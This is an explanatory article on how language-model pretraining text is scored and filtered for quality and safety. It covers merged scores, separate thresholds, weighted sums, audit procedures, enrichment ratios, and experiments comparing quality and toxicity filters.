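# When one data quality score also stands in for safety: what it drops from training text and how to measure the cost

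## How training text is scored and filtered

Large language models learn mostly from the text of public web pages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model processes trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) and learns to predict each one from those before it. The web holds more text than a developer can use, and much of it is advertising, broken formatting, repeated boilerplate or abuse. Developers therefore use a program to give each document a numerical score, and they train the model only on documents that score above a cut-off.

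A *quality score* measures how useful a document is as training text. A *safety score* measures how free it is of a named kind of harmful content, such as insults or private data. In some pipelines, developers rely on one score to remove dangerous pages along with useless ones. An audit of such a score looks for text it drops that two separate scores would have kept, and for what the trained model does badly as a result. Filtering causes some loss even when the scores are well designed, so only the additional loss counts against merging them.

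### From crawl to training set

Most open training sets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots that has run since 2007. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the Allen Institute for AI's own pipeline and gives counts at each step, so we can follow a single page through it. A forum post about tomato blight, for example, would start as one of 252.6 billion documents.

The archive stores the post as raw HTML, so a program must first separate the readable text from the menus and code around it. How it does this can make a considerable difference to the trained model's performance. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark, DCLM, that holds the model and training recipe fixed and varies only the data. Models trained on text from two careful extractors scored 24.1 and 24.5 on its core set of tasks, compared with 20.7 for those trained on Common Crawl's ready-made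 text.

The Olmo 3 pipeline then applies a set of rules. It checks each page's address against a blocklist of spam and adult sites. It drops pages that are too short or too long, have too many symbols or too few letters, repeat themselves, or contain stock spam phrases. A small classifier identifies the language, and the pipeline keeps only English pages. Together, these steps remove 84.6 per cent of the documents. They check only surface features and can remove useful text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a pipeline that began with 245 billion raw pages, found that standard rules at their usual thresholds removed substantial amounts of good technical writing.

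If the tomato post survives, it goes through deduplication. The first pass removes exact copies, which make up 67 per cent of what is left, and the second removes near-copies, which make up 23 per cent of the remainder. A third pass cuts repeated passages out of documents, leaving a collection of 9.7 billion documents, under 4 per cent of the starting number. Removing more duplicates does not always improve the data. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) tried removing duplicates across all 96 of their snapshots at once. In one old snapshot, the 10 per cent of the text they kept was worse than the 90 per cent they removed, with more adverts and keyword lists.

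The post gets a quality score only at this stage. The Olmo 3 team sorts documents into 24 topics and then, within each topic, into 20 bands by score. In their published example curve, they drop the bottom 40 per cent of a topic and include the top 5 per cent seven times in the training data. Most pipelines apply one cut-off to everything. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) describes all such methods as a function that gives a document a number and a mechanism that uses the number to decide what to do with the document. An audit has to examine both, because the same scores can remove a little text or a lot depending on the threshold.

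### Two ways to score quality

The older method scores text by how closely it resembles a curated collection. For GPT-3, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI trained a simple classifier to tell unfiltered Common Crawl from curated text, which consisted of Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. Each crawled document received a score *s* between 0 and 1, and the team kept it if a random draw from a Pareto distribution, with its parameter set to 9, exceeded 1 − *s*. The probability of keeping a document is therefore (2 − *s*)⁻⁹, which is 100 per cent for a score of 1, 42 per cent for 0.9, about 2.6 per cent for 0.5 and 1 in 512 for 0. The team used a random draw to let in some text unlike the curated collections.

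Li and colleagues applied the same idea with different examples. They trained a classifier on about 400,000 documents using fastText, a fast tool that works from words and word pairs. Half the documents were positive examples, drawn from instructions with answers in a dataset called OpenHermes 2.5 and from high-scoring posts on a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The other half were a random sample of web text that had already passed rule-based cleaning. They kept the top 10 per cent of documents the classifier scored. 7-billion-parameter models trained on the filtered text scored 41.0 on the core tasks, against 35.7 when the positive examples came from Wikipedia and 37.5 when they came from an approximation of GPT-3's mix. "Quality" in this tradition means whatever raises benchmark results, and the paper lists safety and fairness among the things still to be covered.

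The newer method uses a large model to rate a sample of text, then trains a small model to predict those ratings. Penedo and colleagues used Llama-3-70B-Instruct to rate 460,000 web pages for educational value from 0 to 5. The prompt adds a point for each of five conditions, none of which mentions harm. They range from "some basic information relevant to educational topics" to being perfectly suited to teaching at primary or grade school. Running a 70-billion-parameter model over the whole web would cost too much, so the team used a small model to turn text into vectors and fitted a linear regression to predict the ratings from them. They applied it to all 15 trillion tokens of their FineWeb dataset and kept documents that scored 3 or more, which produced the 1.3-trillion-token FineWeb-Edu. Test models trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37 per cent on MMLU, a broad exam of school and professional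 subjects, up from 33 per cent, and 57 per cent on ARC, a set of science questions, up from 46 per cent.

These two classifiers are still in use. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), published in November, draws on the datasets built with both. The classifiers select different text, though. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared their selections from one Common Crawl snapshot and found that their lists of the top 1,000 web domains shared only 368.

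### What a resemblance score removes

It is natural to suppose that a classifier of the GPT-3 or DCLM type works by finding web text that looks like the good examples. Nait Saada, Béthune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that this is at best half right. An ideal classifier gives document *x* the score

*s*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) / (*h*(*x*) + *w*(*x*)),

where *h* is how probable the document is in the high-quality set and *w* how probable it is in the ordinary web pool. The ranking therefore depends on the ratio *h*/*w*. Suppose document A has *h* = 8 and *w* = 8 in some unit, and document B has *h* = 2 and *w* = 0.2. A is four times more typical of the good examples, but B scores 0.91 and A scores 0.5, because B is so unlike the pool.

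Experiments with models of 350 million parameters support this. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on the easier ARC questions. But for four of the five high-quality sets, the models first got better at predicting the high-quality set and then got worse as filtering became stricter. With two of the sets, strict filtering left a model worse at predicting the high-quality text than a model trained on the unfiltered pool. When the team divided one high-quality set into tenths by the classifier's score, stricter filtering kept improving prediction of the top tenth but sharply worsened prediction of the bottom tenth. In effect, the classifier also filters its own reference set, giving lower scores to any text in it that looks like ordinary web text.

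Nait Saada and colleagues built a high-quality set large enough to train on directly, and a model trained on it reached 50.1 per cent accuracy. When they instead used the set only as the reference for a new classifier and trained on the classifier's top 1 per cent of the pool, the model reached 53.8 per cent. They advise treating quality filtering as the removal of bad data at scale. They also doubt that the score really measures quality, since it behaved more like a measure of style or subject. They tested only small models on a narrow set of benchmarks, and the benefit of filtering can disappear at larger scale. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), models that were large enough and trained for long enough did best on the unfiltered pool.

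The formula doesn't measure harm, so a clearly written guide to making a poison may score well. Abuse will score low if it is more common in the pool than in the reference set, and ordinary forum talk will score low for the same reason.

### Ways to score safety

The crudest safety filter is a blocklist of web addresses, as in the Olmo 3 pipeline, or of words. C4, a widely used dataset built from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot, discarded every document containing any word from a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene" terms, as *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) explains. This removed court reports that quoted an obscenity as well as pornography.

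A toxicity classifier estimates how likely people are to judge a text insulting, obscene, hateful or threatening. According to *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026), the developers of the open dataset Dolma used one built on word pairs. Developers can also have a large model rate toxicity, as they do for educational value. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), on Portuguese models, describes collecting both ratings and keeping them separate.

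Guardrail models sort text by a written list of harms, such as violence, self-harm or weapons. Developers built them mainly to check what users ask a chatbot and what it answers, but the same design can screen training text. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a similar dedicated classifier for content that its developer's policy prohibits, alongside separate steps for malicious sites, personal information and quality.

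"Safety" in these pipelines covers at least four different things:

| Kind of content | Example | A filter that would probably miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic language | A racist insult in a comment thread | A list of adult web addresses |
| Sexual content | An explicit story in polite prose | A list of obscene words |
| Hazardous knowledge | A clear protocol for growing a dangerous pathogen | A toxicity classifier |
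| Private data | A bank statement left on a public server | All three of the above |

Filtering out private data can require specialised methods. *Olmo 3* found that detecting personal information in its collection of academic PDFs was not useful without knowing the type of document. A conference paper and a bank statement may both give a name and an employer, but only the paper is meant for the public. The team used one language model to look for sensitive details on the first page and a second to identify the type of document, then wrote rules that combined their answers. This removed 4.9 per cent of the PDFs. A claim that a filter "removes unsafe text" is too vague unless it specifies which row of the table it refers to.

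### Terms for measuring what is lost

The *keep rate* is the share of a set of documents, or of their tokens, that survives a filter. FineWeb-Edu keeps 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens, or about 9 per cent. With a threshold of 2 instead of 3, it would keep 5.4 trillion tokens, according to *GneissWeb* (2025), or 36 per cent. Requiring documents to pass several thresholds lowers the keep rate further. In *Edu-QuRating* (2026), three thresholds that each passed half the documents together kept 16.12 per cent. Three unrelated scores would have kept 12.5 per cent, so these three were somewhat correlated.

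A *dialect* is a variety of a language that belongs to a region or community and has its own grammar and vocabulary. In African American Language, for example, "she been married", with the stress on "been", means that she got married long ago and is still married. Filters often drop text written in dialect at higher rates than text in standard English.

A *register* is a kind of writing tied to a situation, such as forum discussion, opinion, narrative or encyclopedia prose. The tomato post could be rewritten as an encyclopedia entry without losing any facts, and its score would probably go up. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia and told it to preserve the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6 or 7 per cent of the pages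 went from rejected to accepted.

*Bits per byte* (BPB) measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. It is the sum of −log₂ of the probability the model gave to each token, divided by the length of the text in bytes. If the sum for a 1,000-byte post is 900 bits, its BPB is 0.9. Dividing by bytes lets us compare models that split text into tokens differently. For scale, a better mix of web topics lowered BPB by an average of 0.056 across the 54 tasks in one *Olmo 3* experiment.

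A *merged score* is one number, or one keep-or-drop decision, that a developer relies on for both quality and safety. The clearest example is Ask-LLM, which Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues introduced in *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs* (2024). A language model is asked whether a text is informative for pretraining, and the probability of "yes" is the score. The prompt defines an informative text as one that is well formatted, contains usable knowledge and has no harmful, racist or sexist content. Ask-LLM worked well as a quality filter, and models trained on the highest-scoring tenth of the data beat models trained on all of it. Xu and colleagues list it as a quality scorer and put toxicity under a separate heading, so their list doesn't show that the score also depends on whether the text is harmful.

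The alternative is *separate gates*, where a document must pass separate thresholds for quality and safety. Under a merged score, a polished but harmful page and a clumsy but harmless one can receive the same number, so no threshold can drop the harmful page and keep the other.

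## Finding where a pipeline merges safety with quality

Developers rarely say that a score merges safety with quality, so an auditor has to work it out from a technical report, a rating prompt or the filtering code. Filter names are a poor guide. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which describes a web dataset from the Chinese company Meituan, lists safety among four measures of "surface-level text quality", but each measure acts as a separate filter. The rule drops any document that falls below the threshold on one of the four, so harm alone can remove a page.

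An auditor can reach a verdict in five steps:

1. List every step that drops documents or changes how often the model sees them. Include steps that someone else applied before the developer took over the data.
2. For each score, find what defines it: a rating prompt, a set of example texts or a batch of human labels. Note whether it mentions harm, and of what kind.
3. Find where the scores turn into a decision, and write that rule as a formula.
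4. Put two imaginary documents through the formula, an eloquent piece of hate and a clumsy but harmless post. See whether any threshold would drop the hate and keep the post.
5. Compare the result with what the developer claims about safety. A score that ignores harm is merged only if someone relies on it to remove harm.

An auditor can easily read a scale backwards. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) tested the quality classifier used for Google's PaLM and GLaM models, which gives 0 to the best text and 1 to the worst. The safety prompt in *Follow the Gradient* (2026) runs from 0 for harmless text to 5 for the most harmful. An auditor should also check how much of each page the scorer reads. *GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of French and English models whose quality classifier read at most 512 tokens of a document, so a long page could hold abuse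 that never affected its score.

### One rating for usefulness and harm

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* distinguishes quality, which developers define by likeness to text they already think good, from toxicity, which they define by the presence of insults, threats or explicit material. A page can therefore be good on both counts, bad on both, or good on one and bad on the other, and a single rating doesn't show which.

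Ask-LLM is the clearest case. Its prompt strictly requires that a document contain no harmful content, but Sachdeva and colleagues rank documents by a single score and keep the top ones. An informative but slightly racist page might still outrank a harmless page with little to teach. When a page scores badly, the score doesn't show which requirement it failed.

Human labels can also merge safety with quality. For the DCLM benchmark, Li and colleagues asked 16 AI students and professors to mark 499 web documents as 0 for bad or 1 for good, according to their usefulness for training. They asked the annotators to consider the benchmark tasks and everyday requests, such as writing a letter or cooking a dish, and to check for harmful content, such as personal information and vulgar language. One of the sample documents marked "bad" is a notice for a church prayer line, with a call schedule, several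 people's names and a phone number. It might deserve a 0 because a model would learn nothing from it or because it contains personal information, and the label doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

The DCLM team used the annotators' labels only to test filters, so these instructions don't show that its released filter merges safety with quality. Three people labelled each document, agreeing 71 per cent of the time on average, and the majority vote counted as the right answer. The team measured how reliably each filter ranked good documents above bad ones. The best and worst fastText classifiers both scored about 73 per cent. Ask-LLM scored about 82 per cent, but a model trained on its selection reached only about 28.5 on the core tasks, compared with more than 31 for models trained on the selections of several fastText classifiers. Ask-LLM's prompt and the annotators' instructions both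 mention harm, which may explain some of their agreement. The released classifier was trained on instruction answers and forum explanations, so the annotators' view of harm did not affect it.

In a rubric, "harmful" can also mean bad for a model's training rather than unsafe. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers two coding models, describes a scale from 0 to 5 for how much a web page contributes to training. A score of 0 means useless, and a score of 1 means "clearly harmful", with severe logic errors, toxic patterns and misinformation as examples. Read literally, the scale puts a toxic rant above an almost empty page and level with a badly reasoned one. Because the scale rates harm to training, a low score should not be taken as evidence that a page is dangerous.

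The safety-only prompt in *Follow the Gradient* tells the rating model to start at 0 and give the highest level that applies, without adding up points. A page of gardening advice with one call to violence in the middle should therefore get a 5, however good the advice. FineWeb-Edu's prompt instead adds up points for educational value, so a page can make up for one missing merit with another. An auditor can look for phrases such as "add a point" and "highest applicable score" to see whether good features can offset bad ones.

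Some developers get their single number from a judge, a large model that rates text, or from a reward model, which learns to predict which of two answers people prefer. A reward model trained on preferences for answers that are both helpful and inoffensive would combine the two judgements from the start. In these cases, the weighting may not be written down anywhere. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a judge rate documents from 1 to 5 on writing style, expertise, educational value, factual density and efficiency, and then overall. No formula connects the five ratings to the overall one, and the paper says the judge in effect learns "a latent aggregation function".

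That overall rating isn't a merged score, because none of the five ratings concerns harm. The team also attached the ratings to documents as a prefix for the model to learn from, rather than using them to drop text. If a judge did cover both harm and quality, an auditor would have to estimate the weight of each by experiment. If the judge gives separate ratings as well as an overall one, the auditor can estimate how much each rating counts with a regression on a few thousand documents. If it gives only one score, the auditor can make small edits, such as adding a slur to a good page or correcting the grammar of a harmless post, and record how much the score changes. Such edits may also reveal preferences that the developer didn't intend. Cui and colleagues think that conventional code was probably rated as good code under their rubric, which rewards polished and professional style.

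### Leaving safety to the quality filter

A developer can merge the safety and quality judgements without mentioning harm in any prompt, by choosing a reference set that is both well written and clean and trusting the classifier to keep similar text. If the reference set contains no abuse and no forum talk in dialect, the formula for an ideal classifier implies that both will score low. A low score doesn't show whether the developer meant to exclude that kind of text or nobody thought to include it.

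To identify this kind of merging, an auditor needs to know why the developer chose the reference set. Li and colleagues preferred DCLM's examples because they raised benchmark results, so safety was not their stated aim. Other cases are harder to classify. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveys 55 technical reports on English language models and sorts their harm-reduction strategies into eight types. Two of the types are really methods of choosing sources: training only on trusted collections such as Wikipedia, and gathering pages by a rule of thumb, such as taking Reddit links with at least three upvotes. Upvotes are evidence that some readers liked a page, but the page could still be harmful.

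The survey includes quality filtering among the eight types and lists GPT-3, Gopher and GLaM under it. This classification shows how readily people count a quality classifier as a safety measure, but it doesn't prove that the developers of all these models expected one to remove harm.

The quality rubric for the Gaperon models shows why an auditor has to ask who relies on a score and for what. Godey and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B rate 500,000 web pages, half in English and half in French, as low, medium or high quality. The criteria were accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar and language, depth of information, and usefulness to a general audience, with none for harm. A forum thread in dialect could lose marks for both its grammar and its narrow audience, while a fluent racist essay would lose marks mainly for accuracy.

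A small classifier learned to predict these ratings and scored the rest of the data. It matched Llama's ratings most of the time, but it rated 77 of the 1,462 test documents that Llama had rated low as high. The team's other steps for web text were statistical rules and the removal of duplicates. Based on this description, the score measures only quality, and the team applied no safety filter to Gaperon's web data. A later developer would merge safety with quality by taking the "high" label to mean that the text was also safe. The English pages came from an existing collection, TxT360, so an auditor would also need to check what its creators had removed.

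### What a weighted sum does

Developers with several ratings for each document often combine them into one number. Poolside found a single quality rating too coarse and too hard to predict. It now combines some of the ratings from Propella, an open model that rates several properties of a document, into a composite score. Poolside names content quality, educational value, information density, content integrity, content ratio and commercial bias. The list includes no safety rating, and Poolside's account of its web data describes no separate safety filter, so the composite belongs with the quality-only scores.

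Suppose that a developer did add safety to a composite. Let quality and safety each run from 0 to 1, with 1 the best, and let the combined score be

*S* = 0.6 × quality + 0.4 × safety.

The developer keeps documents with an *S* of at least 0.6. For four invented documents, the table compares this rule with separate minimums of 0.3 for quality and 0.5 for safety.

| Document | Quality | Safety | *S* | Weighted sum | Separate gates |
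|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear biology lesson | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.92 | Keep | Keep |
| Polished hateful essay | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.65 | Keep | Drop |
| Harmless forum thread in dialect | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.57 | Drop | Keep |
| Pornographic spam | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Drop | Drop |

The two rules agree on the lesson and the spam and disagree on the other two. The essay gets 0.57 from its quality, so it needs only 0.03 from safety to pass. A perfectly written document would pass with a safety score of zero. In this sum, an extra 0.1 of quality always makes up for a loss of 0.15 in safety, whether the page goes from spotless to mildly rude or from offensive to vicious.

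Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the essay scores higher than the thread, so any threshold that keeps the thread also keeps the essay. To guarantee that every surviving document has a safety score of at least 0.5, the developer would have to raise the threshold to 0.8. A completely harmless document would then need a quality score of 0.67 to survive, and most casual writing might score lower than that.

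The thread would rank above the essay if quality had less than about 54 per cent of the total weight, but no choice of weights makes a sum match the gates on every document. The gates keep a document that only just passes both, with 0.3 for quality and 0.5 for safety, and drop one with perfect quality and 0.49 for safety. To do the same, a sum needs a quality weight below 0.015. The gates also drop a perfectly safe document with 0.29 for quality, and to match that as well, the sum would need a quality weight above 0.98.

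The CuraWeb team noticed a similar effect among ratings unrelated to safety. They thought the summed score in an earlier system, SampleMix, tended to keep wordy text with faulty logic and drop insightful technical pages with small flaws in presentation. Their own pipeline first applies gates for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, which cut 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion. It later adds up ratings for knowledge, educational value, helpfulness and reasoning, so a high total can't restore an unsafe page that the gate has already removed.

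In some formulas, a high rating compensates less for a low one than it does in a sum. The CuraWeb team also describes using a harmonic mean for writing quality, because it falls sharply when any one rating is low. The harmonic mean of two numbers is twice their product divided by their sum. It is 0.33 for the hateful essay and 0.50 for the forum thread, which reverses the order the sum gave. An auditor therefore needs the formula, since "we combine several signals" could describe either method.

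A sum can also penalise dialect twice. A fair reader might give a thread 0.5 for quality and 0.95 for safety, for a total of 0.68. The quality classifier misclassifies its dialect grammar as bad writing and takes off 0.1, and the toxicity classifier misclassifies its friendly slang as abuse and takes off 0.15. The thread would survive either error alone, with a total of 0.62, but both together reduce the total to 0.56, and the rule drops it. The separate gates would keep the thread, since its scores of 0.4 and 0.8 are both above the minimum.

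Gates have a version of this problem too. If each of two gates wrongly drops 10 per cent of harmless dialect pages, and their errors are unrelated, together they drop 19 per cent. If both wrongly drop the same pages, the loss is closer to 10 per cent. An auditor can check which estimate is more accurate by measuring how strongly the two scores correlate on dialect text that people have judged harmless. The other ratings are worth checking too, because two with different names may measure much the same thing. In the CuraWeb data, coherence and logic have a correlation of 0.61, so a sum that included both would partly count the same fault twice. Poolside used a statistical method that detects this kind of overlap to help choose its ratings.

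### How little developers disclose

The procedure depends on documentation that often doesn't exist. Stranisci and Hardmeier took most of their 55 reports from the leaderboards of well-known benchmarks and searched each one for words such as "filter", "quality", "toxic" and "hate". For ten models, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Mixtral, they found no mention of any strategy for removing harmful text from the training data. The developers may have had one, but an outsider can't tell whether they separated safety from quality, merged the two or ignored them.

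They also found that disclosure had got worse. Some developers had earlier published detailed documentation and, in the case of C4, both filtered and unfiltered versions of the data. Recent reports tended to describe filtering in very general terms, and few developers released the scripts they had used. The survey's example of a general description comes from *Gemma* (2024), Google's report on its first Gemma open models, which mentions using heuristics and classifiers "to remove harmful or low-quality content".

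That sentence could describe at least two pipelines. Google may have used separate classifiers for harm and quality, each with its own threshold. It may equally have trained one classifier to recognise a mixture of harmful and poor text. The survey lists Gemma among the models that used a toxicity classifier, which is a reasonable guess but more than the sentence supports. An auditor should record the case as unclear.

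Later Gemma documents are not much more helpful on this point. NVIDIA hosts a model card for Gemma 4 31B that describes the training data as "filtered for CSAM, sensitive data, quality, and safety" (CSAM is child sexual abuse material). Listing quality and safety separately hints at separate filters, but the card gives no method, threshold or order of steps. Google (2026) has also published a summary of the Gemma 4 family's training data, last updated on 31 July, and such summaries are another place to look when a technical report is vague.

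When the documents don't settle the question, the auditor can ask the developer for the exact rule and for the scores of a few hundred test pages. These should include well-written harmful pages and badly written harmless ones, because any sensible filter will give the same result on the easy cases. If the scoring model is public, the auditor can run it on the same pages without asking the developer, but this reveals only the scores, not the threshold or what other filters the developer used.

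### The case for merging

Developers have good reasons to want a single score. The most obvious is that it saves computation, because a web crawl contains trillions of tokens and every additional classifier has to read them all. For Godey and colleagues, the saving was small. They needed about 2,800 GPU hours to score 6.5 billion English documents, and a second classifier of the same size would have needed about as many again, less than 0.3 per cent of the more than a million GPU hours in their computing grants. The saving matters more for methods like Ask-LLM, which call a language model for every document, because a separate question about safety could double the computation.

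A developer can get several scores from a single pass over the data. The CuraWeb team trained a 300-million-parameter model on GPT-4o's ratings of 500,000 documents, and in one pass it produces a topic and nine ratings, including one for safety. Combining the tasks may reduce accuracy. When Godey and colleagues trained one model to predict both quality and subject, it did worse than a model trained on quality alone. A developer can easily test whether the same happens with quality and safety by training one joint model and two separate ones on the same labels, then comparing their errors on documents that none of them has seen.

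A single ranking also makes it simple to fill a token allocation. Poolside trained its models on more than 30 trillion tokens from a pool of about 27 trillion unique ones. It uses its composite score to reject 25.8 per cent of web samples outright, then sorts the rest by score to fill each allocation. Strict filtering leaves fewer unique tokens, and Poolside found with its first model that a pipeline built for precision repeated the best data too much. A safety gate would shrink the pool further, but the developer could still rank whatever passed by quality alone. Counting the tokens that pass in a sample would give an estimate of how many would remain.

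Merging safety with quality leaves a developer fewer thresholds to defend if the rubric gives a single rating, but not if the score is a weighted sum of the two. Each threshold needs a justification and labelled examples, and consistent labels are hard to get even for a single yes-or-no question, as the DCLM annotators' 71 per cent agreement shows. With a weighted sum, the developer must choose both a weight and a threshold. That is as many numbers to defend as with separate thresholds for quality and safety, and the weight is harder to explain to an outsider than a minimum standard of safety.

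One argument for the weighted sum is that quality should sometimes make up for apparent harm. A court report that quotes an obscenity might score 0.9 for quality and 0.45 for safety. The weighted sum gives it 0.72 and keeps it, while the gates drop it. The same could happen to a history of wartime propaganda or a page on sexual health. But the sum keeps the hateful essay for the same reason. An auditor can find out which kind of page is more common by having people read a sample of the documents that the sum keeps and the safety gate drops. No measurement will settle how many court reports are worth losing to keep out one hateful essay, because that is a question of values.

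The best argument for merging is that the two judgements usually agree. Much of the spam and pornography on the web is both useless and unsafe, and any reasonable score will remove it. If polished harmful pages and clumsy harmless ones are both rare, a merged score does little damage. An auditor can check this by rating a random sample for quality and safety separately and counting both kinds of page. But even one page in a thousand would be 6.5 million of the English documents that Godey and colleagues scored.

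## Testing whether the score removes harmful text

A developer could defend a merged score that drops harmless dialect and forum talk if it also kept dangerous text out of the training data. An auditor should first check whether it does, since this requires only a labelled sample of documents and no model training. If the score doesn't remove harmful text, the developer has no safety benefit to weigh against the loss of harmless text.

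### The enrichment ratio

The *enrichment ratio* is the keep rate of harmful text divided by the keep rate of all text. If a filter keeps 6 per cent of the pages that promote self-harm and 9 per cent of all pages, the ratio is 0.67. The harmful share after filtering is the share before filtering multiplied by this ratio, so if 1.5 per cent of the original pages promoted self-harm, 1 per cent of the surviving pages do. If the ratio is 1, the filter leaves the harmful share unchanged, and if it is above 1, the filter increases that share.

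The keep rate for harmful text can be misleading on its own. A filter that keeps 9 per cent of all pages, harmful or not, removes 91 per cent of the harmful ones, but so would deleting pages at random. A developer who plans to train on a trillion tokens will still train on a trillion after filtering, so the filter reduces the amount of harmful text in training only if harmful text makes up a smaller share of what it keeps.

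To calculate the ratio, an auditor can:

1. Draw a random sample of the documents that reach the score, after any earlier filters have run.
2. Label each document for every kind of harm that the developer claims to remove, without using the score.
3. Apply the score at the developer's own threshold, and divide the keep rate for each kind of harm by the keep rate for the whole sample.
4. Repeat the calculation at several looser and stricter thresholds, because the ratio can be below 1 at one threshold and above 1 at another.

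If the pipeline repeats high-scoring documents, as Olmo 3's does, the auditor should count each one as many times as the model sees it.

The harm labels have to be independent of the quality score. An auditor who labelled harm with Ask-LLM's prompt would be checking Ask-LLM against itself. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), a paper on a small Hindi model, describes a suitable method. A large model rated 320,000 documents for educational usefulness and, separately, for toxicity. The developers released the labels, so anyone can check how often pages rated highly educational are also toxic.

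Harmful pages are rare, so the sample must be large. If 0.5 per cent of pages contain one kind of harm, a random sample of 100,000 includes about 500 of them. A filter that keeps 9 per cent of pages regardless of harm would keep about 45 of those, but chance alone could put the measured ratio of harmful pages kept to the number expected anywhere between about 0.72 and 1.28. The auditor needs about 3,900 harmful pages to narrow that range to 10 per cent either way. A first pass that deliberately flags too many pages reduces the number that need closer checking. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) used one to cut a million random web pages to about 50,000 candidates.

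The labels also need to be accurate. Mendu and colleagues had two experts label 491 web pages and compared their labels with those from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier trained on forum comments. Perspective API flagged only 51 per cent of the toxic pages, and 20 per cent of the pages it flagged were not toxic. GPT-4o, with a prompt written for the purpose, flagged 79 per cent of the toxic pages, and 13 per cent of its flags were wrong. Mendu and colleagues also trained a small classifier, and most of the pages it wrongly flagged reported hate or violence without endorsing it.

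False alarms like these can distort the ratio badly. Suppose a filter keeps 2 per cent of truly harmful pages, 20 per cent of news reports about harm and 9 per cent of all pages. If a fifth of the flagged pages are news reports and the rest are truly harmful, the filter keeps 5.6 per cent of the flagged pages. The auditor would report a ratio of 0.62 when the true one is 0.22.

### Two quality filters on Common Crawl

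Stranisci and Hardmeier ran a version of this test on text from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot. They trained two quality classifiers in the style of GPT-3's, each on 50,000 good examples and 50,000 random web documents. The good examples came from Wikipedia for one classifier and from OpenWebText, a public imitation of WebText, for the other. They then counted how many sentences each classifier kept overall, and how many it kept among those flagged as toxic by other filters, which were two word lists and three toxicity classifiers.

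| Source of good examples | All sentences kept | Flagged sentences kept | Enrichment ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 85% | 90.5% | 1.06 |
| OpenWebText | 55% | 69.3% | 1.26 |

Both quality filters raised the share of flagged text. If the other filters flagged 2 per cent of the original sentences, they would flag about 2.1 per cent of what the Wikipedia-based classifier kept and 2.5 per cent of what the OpenWebText-based one kept. Stranisci and Hardmeier give one of the underlying figures as 90.5 per cent in their results table and 93.5 per cent in their text. Using the higher figure, the ratio for the Wikipedia-based classifier would be 1.10, which is still an increase.

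No person checked the flags, so the result depends heavily on what the word lists and classifiers count as "toxic". The word list that flagged the most text, several times as much as any of the classifiers, had "dick" among its five most frequent matches. All the sampled text mentions well-known people, so some of those matches are probably men called Dick. The other list's frequent matches include "married to", which is common in biographies. A quality classifier trained on Wikipedia ought to keep such sentences. The ratio for sentences that are actually abusive could therefore be lower than 1.06, and perhaps below 1.

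The three toxicity classifiers also disagreed with each other. One of them, profanity-check, flagged only 35.8 per cent of the sentences flagged by another, a fastText model used for the Dolma dataset. An auditor who repeats the experiment should calculate a separate ratio for each labelling method. Having people read a few hundred of the flagged sentences would also help, since readers often disagree with toxicity flags.

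### What filtering did to trained models in 2023

The enrichment ratio describes the data, but developers care about how the model behaves. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters to test how data choices affect behaviour. They used two datasets, C4 and the Pile, which combines 22 sources such as books, research papers, code and web pages. They varied the age of the data, its sources and how they filtered it, one at a time. The models are small and the classifiers old by current standards, but few other experiments compare a quality filter with a toxicity filter.

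Their quality filter was the classifier from PaLM and GLaM, which recognises text that resembles Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Their toxicity filter was Perspective API. On both scales 1 is the worst score, and the team dropped documents that scored above a cut-off. They also tried the list of obscene words that C4's creators had used, and inverse filters, which removed the highest-quality or the least toxic text.

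They then tested each model in three ways. They fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller, specialised dataset) to answer questions, and averaged its results over about 30 question sets. They also fine-tuned it to recognise hateful or offensive text. To measure toxic generation, they used the model without fine-tuning, gave it the beginnings of texts, and used Perspective API to judge whether its continuations were toxic. The table shows the results as percentage changes from a model trained on all of C4.

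| Filter and cut-off | Text kept | Question answering | Toxic generation | Identifying toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, 0.975 | 91% | +2.5 | +7.3 | −0.1 |
| Quality, 0.95 | 84% | +1.0 | +10.4 | +1.1 |
| Quality, 0.9 | 73% | +1.2 | +11.1 | +1.2 |
| Quality, 0.7 | 46% | +0.7 | +9.6 | +1.8 |
| Inverse quality (best text removed) | 73% | −3.1 | +9.7 | −0.9 |
| Toxicity, 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
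| Toxicity, 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 | −9.0 | −0.9 |
| Toxicity, 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 | −23.8 | −1.6 |
| Toxicity, 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 | −35.0 | −1.8 |
| Toxicity, 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 | −52.1 | −5.2 |
| Inverse toxicity (least toxic text removed) | 92% | +1.7 | +15.6 | +1.4 |
| Obscene word list | 79% | not given | −25.6 | −1.8 |

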